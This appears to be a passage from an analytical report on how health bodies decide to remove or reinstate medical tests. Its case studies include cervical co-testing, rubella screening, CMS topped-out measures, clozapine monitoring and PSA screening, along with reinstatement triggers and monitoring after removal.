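For a test that is cheap and nearly harmless, a review panel can act on the best estimate from existing records, because neither wrongly keeping the test nor wrongly dropping it does much damage. In the table's example with few false positives, keeping a useless test loses 0.6 QALYs per 10,000 patients, while ruling out a worthwhile yield would require testing 100,000 patients without a find, so a trial would cost more than it could save. If the records are too thin to give an estimate, the panel can leave the test alone and work on something else. But it should first multiply the cost per patient by the number of patients. Routine testing before cataract surgery was cheap for each patient but expensive enough in total to justify a trial.

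Those who want to keep a burdensome test should have to show that it helps. With the burden assumed in the table, a little over 1,000 patients without a unique detection would be enough to support removal. If a test finds a lot but nobody knows whether the findings help, as with sentinel node biopsy before SOUND and INSEMA, investigators need a trial that measures outcomes, not just a count of detections. Anyone who now wants to restore routine biopsy for the women those two trials covered should have to meet the revival rule of Prasad and Ioannidis.

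Removing a test for a rare catastrophe should require the strongest evidence, and a count of results that found nothing will seldom be enough. Even the 1,311 patients in the New York brain-death study are far short of the 200,000 in the table. Anyone proposing to remove such a test therefore needs an independent reason to expect it to find nothing, such as the tests that overlap with HBsAg testing or the decline of the Zika virus.

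People who defend a test for a rare disaster should also have to show that the test would detect the event and that somebody would then act in time to prevent the harm. Otherwise, they could justify almost any test, however unlikely it is to find anything, by assuming a large enough disaster. If they meet this requirement but the test's yield is still uncertain, the panel can narrow the test to the people at highest risk, or keep it for a random sample of everyone else, so that evidence keeps accumulating.

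## How medical review bodies decide on removals

The public bodies that set testing rules apply standards of proof in different ways. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening tests and other preventive care. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on screening programmes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chooses the quality measures that hospitals report. The FDA can make the sale of a drug conditional on blood tests.

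| Body | Who may propose | Evidence | Who may comment | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Task Force | Anyone may nominate a topic | Commissioned review of benefits and harms, often with a model | Anyone, for about four weeks | The Task Force's members | Draft, evidence review, final statement with a response to comments |
| UK committee | Anyone, or the committee in its regular reviews | Review against published criteria | Anyone, for about three months | Ministers, on the committee's advice | Evidence review, comments, recommendation |
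| CMS | CMS | Written removal factors | Anyone, usually for 60 days | CMS | Proposed rule, final rule with replies to comments |
| FDA, for clozapine | FDA or the manufacturers, and anyone may petition | Safety data and the record of the monitoring programme | Anyone, in writing or at a public meeting | FDA, after an advisory vote | Briefing papers, vote, decision |

### How the Task Force grades a test

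The Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteers who grade preventive services. They recommend services graded A or B, suggest offering C services selectively and recommend against D services. An I means the evidence is insufficient. Federal law requires most private health plans to cover A and B services free of charge, and more than 150 million people rely on that rule, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Pink ribbons won't keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026). Doctors can still order a test that loses its A or B, but insurers may start to charge for it, and even small charges lead some people to skip care.

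A review starts with a research plan. An outside team then reviews the evidence, and modellers may estimate the benefits and harms over a lifetime of screening. The review body's members publish a draft for comment and later ratify a final version. The USPSTF final statement *Cervical Cancer* (2018) came almost three years after its research plan. It notes that the Task Force does not consider cost when weighing benefits against harms.

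### The removal and return of cervical co-testing

Nearly all cervical cancers follow infection with a high-risk type of HPV. The Pap test checks a sample from the cervix for abnormal cells, the HPV test checks for the virus, and co-testing does both on the same sample. In 2012 the Task Force gave an A grade to Pap testing every three years for women aged 21 to 65, and to co-testing every five years as an option from age 30.

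On 12 September 2017, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) proposed dropping co-testing, which combines cytology (the Pap test) with an HPV test. Its draft statement, *Cervical Cancer* (2017), offered women aged 30 to 65 either cytology alone every three years or the HPV test alone every five. The Task Force reasoned that co-testing led to up to twice as many follow-up tests as the HPV test alone, without detecting more cancer or severe precancerous change. In its model, adding cytology to the HPV test prevented no further cancers but required more than 7,000 additional tests over the lifetimes of 1,000 women, roughly one extra Pap test per woman at each five-yearly visit. It could also lead to more than 100 additional colposcopies, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification.

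This argument rests on incremental yield, but the evidence was indirect. The draft cited clinical trials as well as the model, but no trial had compared co-testing with the HPV test alone. Three trials had compared the HPV test with cytology, and four had compared co-testing with cytology. The trials' methods varied too much for the reviewers to pool their results.

The grading system also had no grade that fit the finding. The Task Force accepted in its draft that co-testing had substantial benefits compared with no screening, so a D grade would have been wrong. The objection to co-testing was that a simpler strategy worked as well, and the grades do not compare one test with another. The Task Force therefore left co-testing without a grade. The Prevent Cancer Foundation's *USPSTF Cervical Cancer Screening Guidelines and the Importance of Co-Testing* (2018), an advocacy briefing, pointed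 out that health plans would then no longer have to cover it.

Maureen Phipps of the Task Force told Kahl (2017) that the members wanted comments to "make sure we are getting it right". The Task Force extended the comment period from 9 October to 13 October. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists asked the Task Force to keep co-testing and warned that insurers might refuse to pay. The American Academy of Family Physicians also objected, according to *USPSTF Updates Cervical Cancer Screening Regimen* (Crawford, 2018).

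In its final statement of August 2018, the Task Force restored co-testing every five years, with the same A grade as the other two options. It reported that many commenters had asked for a clearer account of how co-testing differs from the HPV test alone. Several wanted the model explained, and some said that too few tests had FDA approval for use as the only screening test. The Task Force wrote that it now listed all three strategies "in response to these comments." It also added a table comparing them and published more of the model's inputs.

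| | Draft, 2017 | Final, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Options for women aged 30 to 65 | Cytology, HPV test | Cytology, HPV test, co-testing |
| Trials of the HPV test against cytology | 3 | 4 |
| Trials of co-testing against the HPV test | 0 | 0 |
| Extra colposcopies from co-testing, per 1,000 women, compared with the HPV test | More than 100 | 5 |
| Strategies the Task Force preferred | Cytology alone, HPV test alone | Cytology alone, HPV test alone |

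The change in the colposcopy estimate removed much of the argument about harm. The draft's figure was based on doctors using cytology to decide which women with a positive HPV test needed a colposcopy, so the two figures may reflect different follow-up rules. The Task Force did not mention the change in its response to comments, so readers cannot tell whether a commenter found an error, the modellers revised their work, or the Task Force chose another comparison.

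The comments arguably corrected a mistake. The academy representing family doctors, who do not earn their living from laboratory tests, also objected. Crawford quotes its medical director for public health, Jennifer Frost, who was pleased that the Task Force had made changes addressing the academy's concerns. The shortage of approved tests was also an obstacle. A clinic whose laboratory had no HPV test approved for use alone could have been left with cytology as its only covered option, although the trials had generally found cytology less sensitive.

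But companies that sold the tests campaigned. Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, published *You Can Protect Women's Access to Co-Testing* (2017), which took readers through the comment form and suggested four talking points. One of them called the draft "a significant change from current practice". The chief executive of Hologic, which makes both kinds of test, is quoted in CLP Magazine using the same phrase. A review body that counts such comments as separate opinions will overestimate how many people reached the view independently.

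Pathologists, who interpret Pap tests, claimed credit for the reversal. *An advocacy victory* (2018), published in a pathology journal, attributes it to advocacy by professional organisations and individuals, and describes how the major US pathology organisations worked together. Some participants in the medical debate also had commercial ties. Spitzer, in *It's too soon to discard cotesting in cervical cancer*, disclosed consulting fees from Hologic. Alagia and Kaufman, two Quest physicians, complained that the Task Force relied too much on European research and excluded American data.

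Their complaint deserved an answer regardless of who paid them. Quest Diagnostics cited its own study, in which the HPV test alone missed one in five women with cervical cancer. That share is high, but it does not show how many more cancers co-testing would prevent with repeated screening, because a later test may catch an abnormality before it becomes cancer. In the Task Force's model, HPV testing alone and co-testing each prevented about 17.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 16.5 for cytology alone.

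The comments probably improved the statement, and the lobbying probably helped restore co-testing. The Task Force still preferred the other two strategies and still thought co-testing might lead to more tests and procedures, so its recommendation had changed more than its view of the evidence. A shortage of approved HPV tests was a good reason to keep co-testing for a few years. If that was the deciding reason, the Task Force should have said so and set a date to review the decision.

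A later draft, from December 2024, partly returns to the earlier position. For women aged 30 to 65, it lists the HPV test alone every five years as the preferred option, with cytology alone or co-testing as alternatives. The Task Force resumed work on this update on 19 November 2026. The 2018 statement remains in effect until the Task Force publishes a final version.

### The end of rubella screening in England

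The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in each of the four nations, who make the decisions. Anyone can propose a topic, but the committee also regularly reviews its existing recommendations, so it can reconsider a programme that nobody has campaigned against. Reviewers compare the evidence with published criteria for the disease, the test, the treatment and the programme as a whole.

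Rubella in early pregnancy can cause miscarriage or leave a baby deaf, blind or with a damaged heart. For decades the National Health Service (NHS) offered pregnant women a blood test for rubella antibodies. Women without antibodies could not have the vaccine until after the birth, because it contains live virus, so the test could not protect that pregnancy.

The committee recommended ending the screening after a review in 2012, and England stopped it on 1 April 2016. Health officials gave four reasons. Rubella had become so rare in the UK that it met the World Health Organization's definition of elimination, infections in pregnancy were very rare, the test could give inaccurate results that caused needless worry, and vaccination before pregnancy protected women better. Only one of these reasons concerned accuracy, and even a perfectly accurate test would have come too late to protect the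 current pregnancy.

England stopped routinely screening pregnant women for rubella antibodies but kept testing for those who develop a rash or have contact with someone who may have rubella. Midwives and family doctors were still expected to check women's vaccination records and offer missing doses after the birth. These measures covered most of what the screening had done for individual women, but they did not replace its yearly figures on how many pregnant women lacked antibodies. Those figures could have been an early sign of falling immunity, and they would still be useful because the case for removal depends on high vaccination rates.

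Screening continued for almost four years after the 2012 review. If the committee was right, hundreds of thousands of women a year were still having a test with little purpose. Even when an advisory body explains its reasons well, it may not have the power to make anyone act on them promptly.

### Medicare's rule for topped-out measures

CMS requires hospitals to report measures such as the share of heart attack patients who receive a recommended drug. These are tests of hospitals, and the agency has written down eight grounds for removing one. They are that:

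- hospitals score so high, with so little variation, that the measure no longer distinguishes them (a "topped-out" measure)
- the measure no longer matches clinical guidelines
- a more widely applicable measure is available
- better scores do not lead to better outcomes for patients
- another measure is more closely linked to those outcomes
- the measure has harmful side effects
- hospitals cannot feasibly collect it
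- its costs outweigh its benefits, a ground that CMS added in 2018.

CMS calls a measure topped out only if it passes two statistical tests. The 75th and 90th percentiles of hospital scores must be statistically indistinguishable, which CMS takes to mean less than two standard errors apart:

P₉₀ − P₇₅ < 2 × s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, and N is the number of hospitals. The truncated coefficient of variation (TCV) must also be no more than 0.10. To calculate it, analysts discard the highest 5% and lowest 5% of scores, then divide the standard deviation of the rest by their mean:

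TCV = s_trunc / mean_trunc ≤ 0.10

The invented measures below each cover 3,000 hospitals, scored from 0 to 100.

| | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th and 90th percentiles | 100 and 100 | 97 and 99 | 100 and 100 |
| Standard deviation, all hospitals | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Two standard errors | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Truncated mean | 98.8 | 94 | 85 |
| Truncated standard deviation | 1.5 | 4 | 17 |
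| TCV | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.20 |
| Topped out? | Yes | No | No |

Measure B stays because scores at its best hospitals still differ by more than 0.22 points. The top hospitals on measure C have identical scores, but many others score much lower, so the measure still shows where care is poor.

A written formula makes it harder to remove an embarrassing measure by calling it uninformative. But the standard error grows as the number of hospitals falls, so a measure passes the percentile test more easily in a small programme, just as an undersized study is more likely to find no effect. With a standard deviation of 6 and a gap of 1 point, a measure would pass with 100 hospitals, where two standard errors is 1.2, and fail with 3,000.

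The TCV also depends on whether analysts count successes or failures. If hospitals give the right drug to 97% of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the TCV is 0.02. The same results expressed as a 3% failure rate give a TCV of 0.67. Discarding the lowest 5% of scores removes 150 of the 3,000 hospitals from the calculation, and these are the hospitals a safety measure is most needed to identify. A reviewer should look at their scores separately before agreeing that a measure has achieved its purpose.

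CMS does not have to remove a measure that passes the formula. The agency proposes removals in its yearly hospital payment rule, takes comments, and replies to them in the final rule. In 2012 it suspended four topped-out measures, including one on giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival, instead of deleting them, which let it restart data collection if hospitals' performance slipped. CMS can also act without waiting for the yearly rule when a measure may be endangering patients. It did so at the end of 2008 with a measure that encouraged early use of beta-blockers after a heart attack, because newer evidence suggested this could harm some patients.

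### Clozapine without compulsory reporting

Clozapine is the most effective drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. In a small share of patients it causes severe neutropenia, a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Patients in the United States have therefore had regular blood counts since the drug went on sale there in 1990. The usual schedule is weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

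The FDA enforced blood-count monitoring for clozapine through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a set of conditions on how a drug may be prescribed and dispensed. Prescribers and pharmacies had to enrol, and prescribers had to report each patient's blood counts to a central system. If the paperwork was missing, a pharmacy might not dispense the drug. A patient who misses clozapine for two days or more has to restart at a low dose, and a longer gap can bring the psychosis back. The reporting system could therefore harm patients whose blood counts were normal.

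In November 2024, the FDA asked two of its advisory committees to review the REMS programme at a joint public meeting. Studies from several countries had found that most severe neutropenia occurs in the first months of treatment and is rare after the first year. Patients, relatives and doctors described interrupted treatment and said the programme discouraged doctors from prescribing the drug at all. The advisers voted 14 to 1 that the REMS was no longer necessary.

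The evidence on compulsory blood monitoring for clozapine could not show directly what would happen without it. Every American patient in the records had been under some form of compulsory monitoring, so a low death rate might mean that the danger was small or that the monitoring worked. In response, FDA stopped enforcing the blood tests but still recommends them on the schedule in the prescribing information, which also keeps its boxed warning about severe neutropenia. FDA announced in February 2025 that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the REMS, the safety programme that enforced the tests, and formally ended the programme in June.

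This division was sensible because most of the harm people described came from the reporting rules. But it depends on doctors continuing to order the tests when nobody checks, and ending the central reports removed the easiest way to find out whether they do.

### Pressure, interests and the power to decide

Written criteria do not always determine the outcome. In the Netherlands, a national institute judges publicly insured care by its effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, necessity and feasibility. In *What influences the outcome of active disinvestment processes in healthcare?*, Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2021) studied five attempts to stop paying for care, including sleeping pills and other benzodiazepines, a drug for the rare Fabry disease, and help to quit smoking. From 37 interviews with people involved, they found that the four criteria played no consistent role.

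Pressure from providers and patients mattered much more. Interventions that lost their funding had met little organised resistance, while those that kept it had strong defenders. Doctors and other providers had the most influence, though whether they used it depended partly on their financial interests. Poorly organised patients found it harder to object. In one case the government stopped funding an intervention and later reversed its decision. An interviewee attributed the reversal to lobbying by the health sector.

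Rotteveel and colleagues chose five contrasting cases from 34, none of them a screening test, and asked people to recall decisions made up to 11 years earlier. Their results therefore cannot show how often pressure determines the outcome, though they are consistent with the co-testing case.

Review panels should let people with a financial interest in a test comment on it, because the people who run a test often know the most about it. In 2017, for example, pathologists were well placed to know which HPV tests laboratories could use. A panel can require everyone who comments to disclose any income from the test, and it can group identical comments together. Its published reply should then identify the argument or data that changed its mind. If the Task Force had done this in 2018, readers would know how it accounted for the 100 extra colposcopies.

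It also helps to separate the proposer from the decider. People who have spent two years building a case for removal judge the opposing case poorly, and so do people who profit from the test. The UK arrangement separates the two roles most clearly, although it leaves the decision to ministers, who may give more weight to press coverage than to evidence. CMS both proposes and decides, so the main check on it is its duty to answer comments in public. FDA also made its own decision on clozapine, but only after outside advisers had voted 14 to 1 in public, and it would have had to explain going against that vote.

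Partial removal made the decisions on rubella and clozapine easier to accept. In the Dutch cases, too, the outcome depended partly on whether policymakers could soften the consequences for current patients. But a compromise can also become a way to avoid deciding, as may have happened with co-testing.

The Dutch system, like Medicare with the brain stent, sometimes pays for a promising treatment only if researchers study it. It also sets a period, usually four years, after which it decides again whether to pay. A test adopted with such a deadline would come up for review automatically.

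### When the review body stops working

These procedures depend on the review body existing and meeting. In April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) dissolved the Advisory Committee on Heritable Disorders in Newborns and Children, which advised on the national list of conditions for newborn screening. The committee had been about to vote on adding two diseases, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and metachromatic leukodystrophy. HHS later asked for public comments on both and added them in December 2025 without a public vote by independent experts. A health secretary could presumably remove a condition in the same way.

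The Task Force survived but did not meet for more than a year and a half. Luhby (2026), in *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*, reports that the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in 2025 that the health secretary can appoint its members. HHS cancelled that July's meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and HHS postponed the March 2026 meeting without explanation. According to Nguyen (2026), in *RFK Jr. vows to overhaul preventative medicine*, five members whose terms expired in December 2025 were not replaced. The Task Force also failed to submit its yearly report to Congress.

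Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that the Task Force had been "lackadaisical and negligent for 20 years" and promised transparency. In May he removed its chair and vice chair. He wrote to them that this would protect the validity of the Task Force's future actions, but did not specify the risk. In September HHS filled eight seats, half the panel. The Los Angeles Times reports that 17 senators asked how HHS had chosen the new members, since the nomination period had shrunk from about a year to a month. The senators also noted that the agency that runs the panel's evidence reviews had lost about 80% of its staff.

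When a review body is suspended, its old decisions stay in force, which keeps useless tests in place along with useful ones. Suspension also delays improvements. In HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026), two former Task Force leaders say that the administration blocked a recommendation endorsing self-testing for cervical cancer as an alternative to the Pap test. Self-testing might reach women who are not screened at all, and the Task Force found in 2018 that being screened matters far more than the choice of test.

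The Cancer Letter's *USPSTF convenes first meeting in over a year* (2026) confirms that deliberations resumed in November 2026. AcademyHealth, an organisation for health services researchers, gives a mixed account of the two-day meeting in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). The Task Force livestreamed much of it, which was new, and members asked whether services do more good than harm for people without symptoms. But all 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas HHS used to ask candidates to sell conflicting investments. The agency's director said it would publish members' non-financial conflicts but not their financial ones. Schwitzer (2026), in *Kennedy & crew’s chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages*, quotes a New York Times report that three new members had to withdraw from the cervical screening discussion because of conflicts.

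Some members said that HHS officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. When members asked whether the text could go back for public comment, they were told that the changes were only editorial, and some disagreed. AcademyHealth points out that the public cannot judge whether the changes were only editorial without seeing both versions. In 2018, anyone could compare the draft with the final statement and see that co-testing had returned, even if the reasons given were incomplete.

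## Monitoring after removal and reinstating a test

A dropped test no longer produces results, so a mistaken removal has to be detected from other data. Whoever removes the test should decide in advance what to count and at what number to reinstate the test. Counting should start before the removal to provide a baseline for later figures.

### What to count

Continued use of the test is the easiest thing to check. If half the staff still order it, a steady rate of missed cases is weak evidence that removal was safe.

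For diseases that get worse over time, the usual warning sign is a rise in late-stage cases. These should be counted per 100,000 people, not as a share of all diagnoses. Suppose a region finds 1,000 cancers a year, 50 of them late. If it ends a screening test and 300 harmless cancers go undetected, the late share rises from 5% to 7% although nobody is worse off. A region that expects 100 late cases a year will often record anything from 80 to 120 by chance, so it probably wouldn't notice a 10% rise without pooling its figures with other regions.

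Missed cases also come to light when a patient develops symptoms, a later test is positive, or a pathologist finds the disease after death. For each case, a reviewer should ask whether the dropped test would have caught it. A blood service can freeze a sample of every donation so that it can run the old test if a recipient falls ill. The number of missed cases found in these ways is only a minimum, since most never reach a reviewer.

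The best way to monitor a removal is to keep giving the test to a random sample of patients. If a hospital tests one patient in 20, it can still measure the test's incremental yield directly, with a twentieth of the cost and false alarms. Results arrive within months because the hospital doesn't have to wait for disease to progress. However, the sample can't show whether the extra detections help patients, and it will be too small to detect very rare disasters.

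### Writing a reinstatement trigger

A reinstatement trigger is a condition, written down when a test is removed, for bringing it back. It should specify the measure, the data source, the threshold, the period covered, the person who checks, and what happens once the threshold is met.

The test in the earlier worked example did more harm than good when it made fewer than 3 unique detections per 10,000 patients. A health service with 200,000 patients a year could drop it but keep testing a random 10,000 each year. It could require the testing committee to restore the test for everyone within 60 days if the laboratory records four or more unique detections in the sample within a calendar year. Alternatively, it could wait two years and require at least seven detections among 20,000 patients. The table shows how often each rule would restore the test.

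| True unique detections per 10,000 | Four or more in 10,000 patients | Seven or more in 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 (break-even) | 35% | 39% |
| 5 | 73% | 87% |
| 8 | 96% | 99.6% |

The two-year version makes fewer mistakes at rates well away from the break-even point, but if the test was valuable, 190,000 more patients go without it before anyone acts. A service that is more worried about wrongly removing a test can set a lower threshold for reinstating it and accept that it will sometimes restore a useless one.

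Some triggers should take effect before any cases are missed. If the argument for removing a test depends on a particular circumstance, a change in that circumstance can be the trigger. HBsAg testing should return if a blood service drops anti-HBc, and routine rubella screening in pregnancy should come up for review if vaccination rates fall far enough.

The response to a trigger should depend on how clear the signal is. Four detections in a random sample have an obvious meaning, so the hospital can restore the test automatically. A rise in late-stage disease may have several causes, so it should prompt a review with a deadline. The plan should also specify when sampling ends if no trigger occurs. Otherwise the hospital may keep running a useless test on 5% of its patients indefinitely.

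### Two trials of prostate screening

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test measures a protein in the blood that both normal and cancerous prostate cells make. A high level can mean cancer, but it can also come from a benign enlarged prostate or vigorous exercise. The US Task Force has changed its advice on the test repeatedly, as a history in LeLaurin, Pluta and colleagues (2025), in *Time to de-implementation of low-value cancer screening practices*, shows. (As before, D advises against a test and I means insufficient evidence.)

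| Year | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1996 | D for all men |
| 2002 | I for all men |
| 2008 | I under 75, D from 75 |
| 2012 | D for all men |
| 2018 | C from 55 to 69, D from 70 |

The 2012 grade relied mainly on two large trials that published their first results in 2009. According to *Recent decline in prostate cancer incidence in the United States*, the American trial, PLCO, found no difference in prostate cancer deaths between screened and unscreened men, while the European trial, ERSPC, found a small benefit.

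Many men in PLCO's supposedly unscreened control group had PSA tests, because testing was already common in the United States when the trial began and nobody could stop them from having it. The trial's first report estimated that 40% of the control group had a PSA test in the first year and 52% in the sixth, compared with about 85% of the screening group. Other accounts give different figures because they count different things. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Brazil* gives 44%, and *Most of patients with localized prostate cancer will be treated*, an opinion piece, gives over 80% and counts tests before the trial. In a 2016 reanalysis, Shoag, Mittal and Hu reported that about 90% of the control group had at least one test before or during the trial.

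On the lower figures, PLCO compared a heavily tested group with one tested somewhat less. If universal screening cut deaths by 20%, a trial with 85% of one group tested and 52% of the other would show about 7% fewer deaths in the more-tested group. After 13 years, PLCO's 95% confidence interval ran from 13% fewer deaths to 36% more, so the trial could not rule out a benefit of that size. It was reasonable evidence that yearly screening added little to the testing American men were already having, but a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped being tested.

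ERSPC had a cleaner comparison and has followed its men for much longer. Universimed's *Long-Term Outcomes from a Landmark Prostate Cancer Screening Trial* reports that screening prevented 7 prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men after 9 years and 22 after 23 years. By then, 1.4% of the screening group and 1.6% of the control group had died of the disease. *European study of prostate cancer screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Månsson, 2025) reports one death prevented for every 456 men invited (95% interval 306 to 943), compared with one for every 628 at 16 years. Over the same period, the number of diagnoses for each death prevented fell from 18 to 12.

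Two-thirds of the benefit of PSA screening appeared after the ninth year. A health service that ended screening and tracked deaths for five years would see almost no effect, even if the decision was leading to more deaths.

### Testing and metastatic disease after 2012

Testing fell modestly after the Task Force's advice. The share of men aged 50 and over who reported PSA screening went from 40.6% in 2008 to 30.8% in 2013. Among men aged 70 to 74 in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the screening rate fell from 37.0% in 2011 to 32.8% in 2015. By 2019 it had risen to 50.3%, although the Task Force still recommended against testing at that age.

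Meanwhile, more men were diagnosed with cancer that had already spread. *Trends in Incidence of Metastatic Prostate Cancer in the US* (Desai, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) analysed 836,282 patients in a national cancer registry. Before the Task Force changed its recommendations, the rate of metastatic prostate cancer was stable in men aged 45 to 74 and falling in older men. Afterwards it rose at all ages. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Brazil* cites an American analysis in which the rate grew by 5.0% a year from 2010 to 2016, or about a third in total.

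Patient groups treat this increase as proof that less screening led to later diagnoses. ZERO Prostate Cancer argues that screening rates fell because of the Task Force and that men "were diagnosed at stages too advanced for effective treatment". That may be true of some men, and a fall in testing is a plausible cause of more late diagnoses. Desai and colleagues suggest only that the increase might be associated in time with changes in policy or practice.

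The timing does not fit the stronger claim well. The rise began in 2010, but the Task Force did not publish its draft advice against testing men of any age until October 2011. Only its 2008 advice, on men aged 75 and over, came before the rise.

The drop in testing also doesn't easily explain the size of the increase in metastatic cases. If the survey figures are right, the share of men going without a test rose from 59.4% to 69.2%. Even if testing prevented every metastatic case among the men who had it, that change would increase such cases by only about 16%, half the actual increase. This calculation is rough, because some men are tested only every few years and because biopsies fell over the same period, as *Association of the USPSTF Grade D Recommendation Against Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* mentions. If doctors were also ignoring more high results, metastatic cases could have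 risen more than the drop in testing implies. But something else probably contributed. For example, better scans can find spread that older ones missed, so more men are counted as metastatic without any change in their disease.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Brazil* mentions several studies in which a larger share of the men diagnosed after 2012 had aggressive tumours. That share rises when less testing finds fewer harmless tumours, even if aggressive tumours are no more common. The rate of metastatic cases per 100,000 men doesn't depend on how many harmless tumours are found, so the registry figures deserve more attention.

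Later trends are also inconclusive. *US prostate cancer rates rose annually over the past decade* (El-Naas, 2025) reports that prostate cancer diagnoses fell by 6.4% a year before 2014 and have risen by 3% a year since. *Prostate Cancer Awareness Month* (American Cancer Society, 2026) reports that the increase continued to 2022 and was steepest in advanced disease. Testing of older men had been recovering for several of those years. The pattern could be due to the delay between a missed test and a late diagnosis, or to a cause unrelated to testing.

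The best estimate of what American men lost therefore comes from ERSPC, not the registry. A fall of 10 percentage points means that about 100,000 of every million men stopped being tested. If they never went back, and if the European results apply to them, there would be about 220 more deaths from prostate cancer and about 2,600 fewer diagnoses over 23 years. Around 16,000 of the million would die of the disease anyway, so deaths would rise by about 1.4%, which is far too little to detect in national mortality figures.

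### Overdiagnosis and the return of the test

Those 2,600 diagnoses are the argument for dropping the test. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and surgery or radiotherapy can then leave him incontinent or impotent without any benefit. A monitoring plan that tracks only metastatic disease would capture the harm of ending PSA screening but not the benefit, so it should also count biopsies and unnecessary operations.

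The balance between the two sides depends mostly on treatment. Suppose that preventing a death from prostate cancer gains 8 QALYs. With 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented, screening breaks even when each man with an extra diagnosis loses two-thirds of a QALY, leaving out false alarms. A man who lives for 15 years with the side effects of surgery he didn't need could easily lose that much, but one under active surveillance, where the doctor only monitors the tumour, should lose a good deal less.

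The Task Force partly reversed itself in 2018, giving testing a C grade for men aged 55 to 69, to be offered only to those who want it after hearing about the benefits and harms. Clinical Advisor's *Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports that more evidence had made the Task Force more certain that screening reduces deaths and metastatic disease. Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, considers the new data limited. He also points to later trials in which immediate surgery or radiotherapy saved no more lives over 15 years than active surveillance. That finding helps the case for screening, because a diagnosis does less harm if men can safely put off treatment, but it also raises doubts about how much is gained by finding these tumours early.

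American and British advice has since moved further apart. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee concluded that PSA screening of all men was "likely to cause more harm than good". It recommended a test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who carry a BRCA2 gene variant and have a family history of certain cancers, LBC's *Health chiefs reject calls for mass prostate cancer screening for all men* reports. The committee's chairman, Mike Richards, said doctors still can't reliably tell which prostate cancers need treatment and that overdiagnosis remains high despite MRI scans before biopsy.

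Richards also said that screening does not improve overall survival. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ERSPC could not have detected a fall of 0.2 percentage points in total deaths. The trial had about 160,000 men, and if half had died of any cause by 23 years, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in total deaths would be about half a percentage point either way. Still, prostate cancer does cause few of the deaths in this age group, as the remark implies.

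The British government accepted the advice but set aside £20 million to open a screening trial, Transform, to all eligible Black men aged 45 to 74, who have twice the usual risk. The expansion depends on the first stage of the trial succeeding (Clarke, *All black men aged 45-74 to be offered screening for prostate cancer*). It is a good way to handle a group for which the committee found the evidence uncertain, because researchers can collect data while the men get the test.

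The American Cancer Society began recommending regular prostate cancer screening in November 2026. Since 2010 it had advised men at average risk to discuss the test with a doctor. It now recommends testing them every two years from 50 to 69, and testing Black men and men with a strong family history yearly from 45. CBS News' *Regular prostate cancer screening recommended under new American Cancer Society guidelines* reports that the society no longer recommends screening at 75 and discourages it from 80. Robert Smith, who co-wrote the guideline, told MedPage Today that the Task Force did not have the latest European results in 2018. Bankhead's *Major Change to Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines* also quotes him as saying, "We have good protocols for avoiding harms." Several guideline authors disclosed ties to the drug industry.

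The society's recommendation differs from what the Task Force rejected in 2012. Doctors should now repeat a high result before acting on it and consider an MRI scan before a biopsy. HealthDay's *Guidelines Updated for Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026) adds that patients should know beforehand that active surveillance is the expected first step for low-risk cancers. If doctors follow this, the harms should be smaller than in the older trials, and the society's position is defensible. Richards evidently doubts that the harms will be small enough.

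The Task Force's 2018 grades still stand. It began an update with a draft research plan in October 2023, according to USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2023), but has not issued new advice. In 2012, the Task Force could have written a trigger that set a date for reviewing each new ERSPC report and called for a regional comparison if metastatic cases per 100,000 men rose. Comparing places where testing had fallen a lot with places where it had hardly changed would have been more informative than the national trend.

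### When payment for a measure ends

Removing a measure can also change the behaviour it measured. *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester and colleagues, 2010) covers 35 medical facilities run by Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California. Kaiser paid the facilities for meeting targets, including one for screening patients with diabetes for retinal damage. The share of patients screened rose from 84.9% to 88.1% while the payments lasted, from 1999 to 2003, then fell every year for the next four years, to 80.5%.

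Cervical screening similarly rose from 77.4% to 78.0% over two years with payments and fell to 74.3% over five years without them. When Kaiser brought the payments back, screening began to rise again. This makes it more likely that the payments caused these changes, although the study had no comparison group.

*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin et al., 2018) examined 2,819 general practices in England, where the NHS stopped paying practices for their performance on 12 quality measures in 2014. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year but hardly changed on six measures that still carried payments.

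Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62.3 percentage points, while thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid dropped by 12.1 points. Doctors have to enter advice in the record themselves, whereas laboratory results are usually added automatically. Much of the drop in recorded advice may therefore have occurred because doctors still gave the advice but stopped recording it. The drop in thyroid tests is probably closer to the actual change in care.

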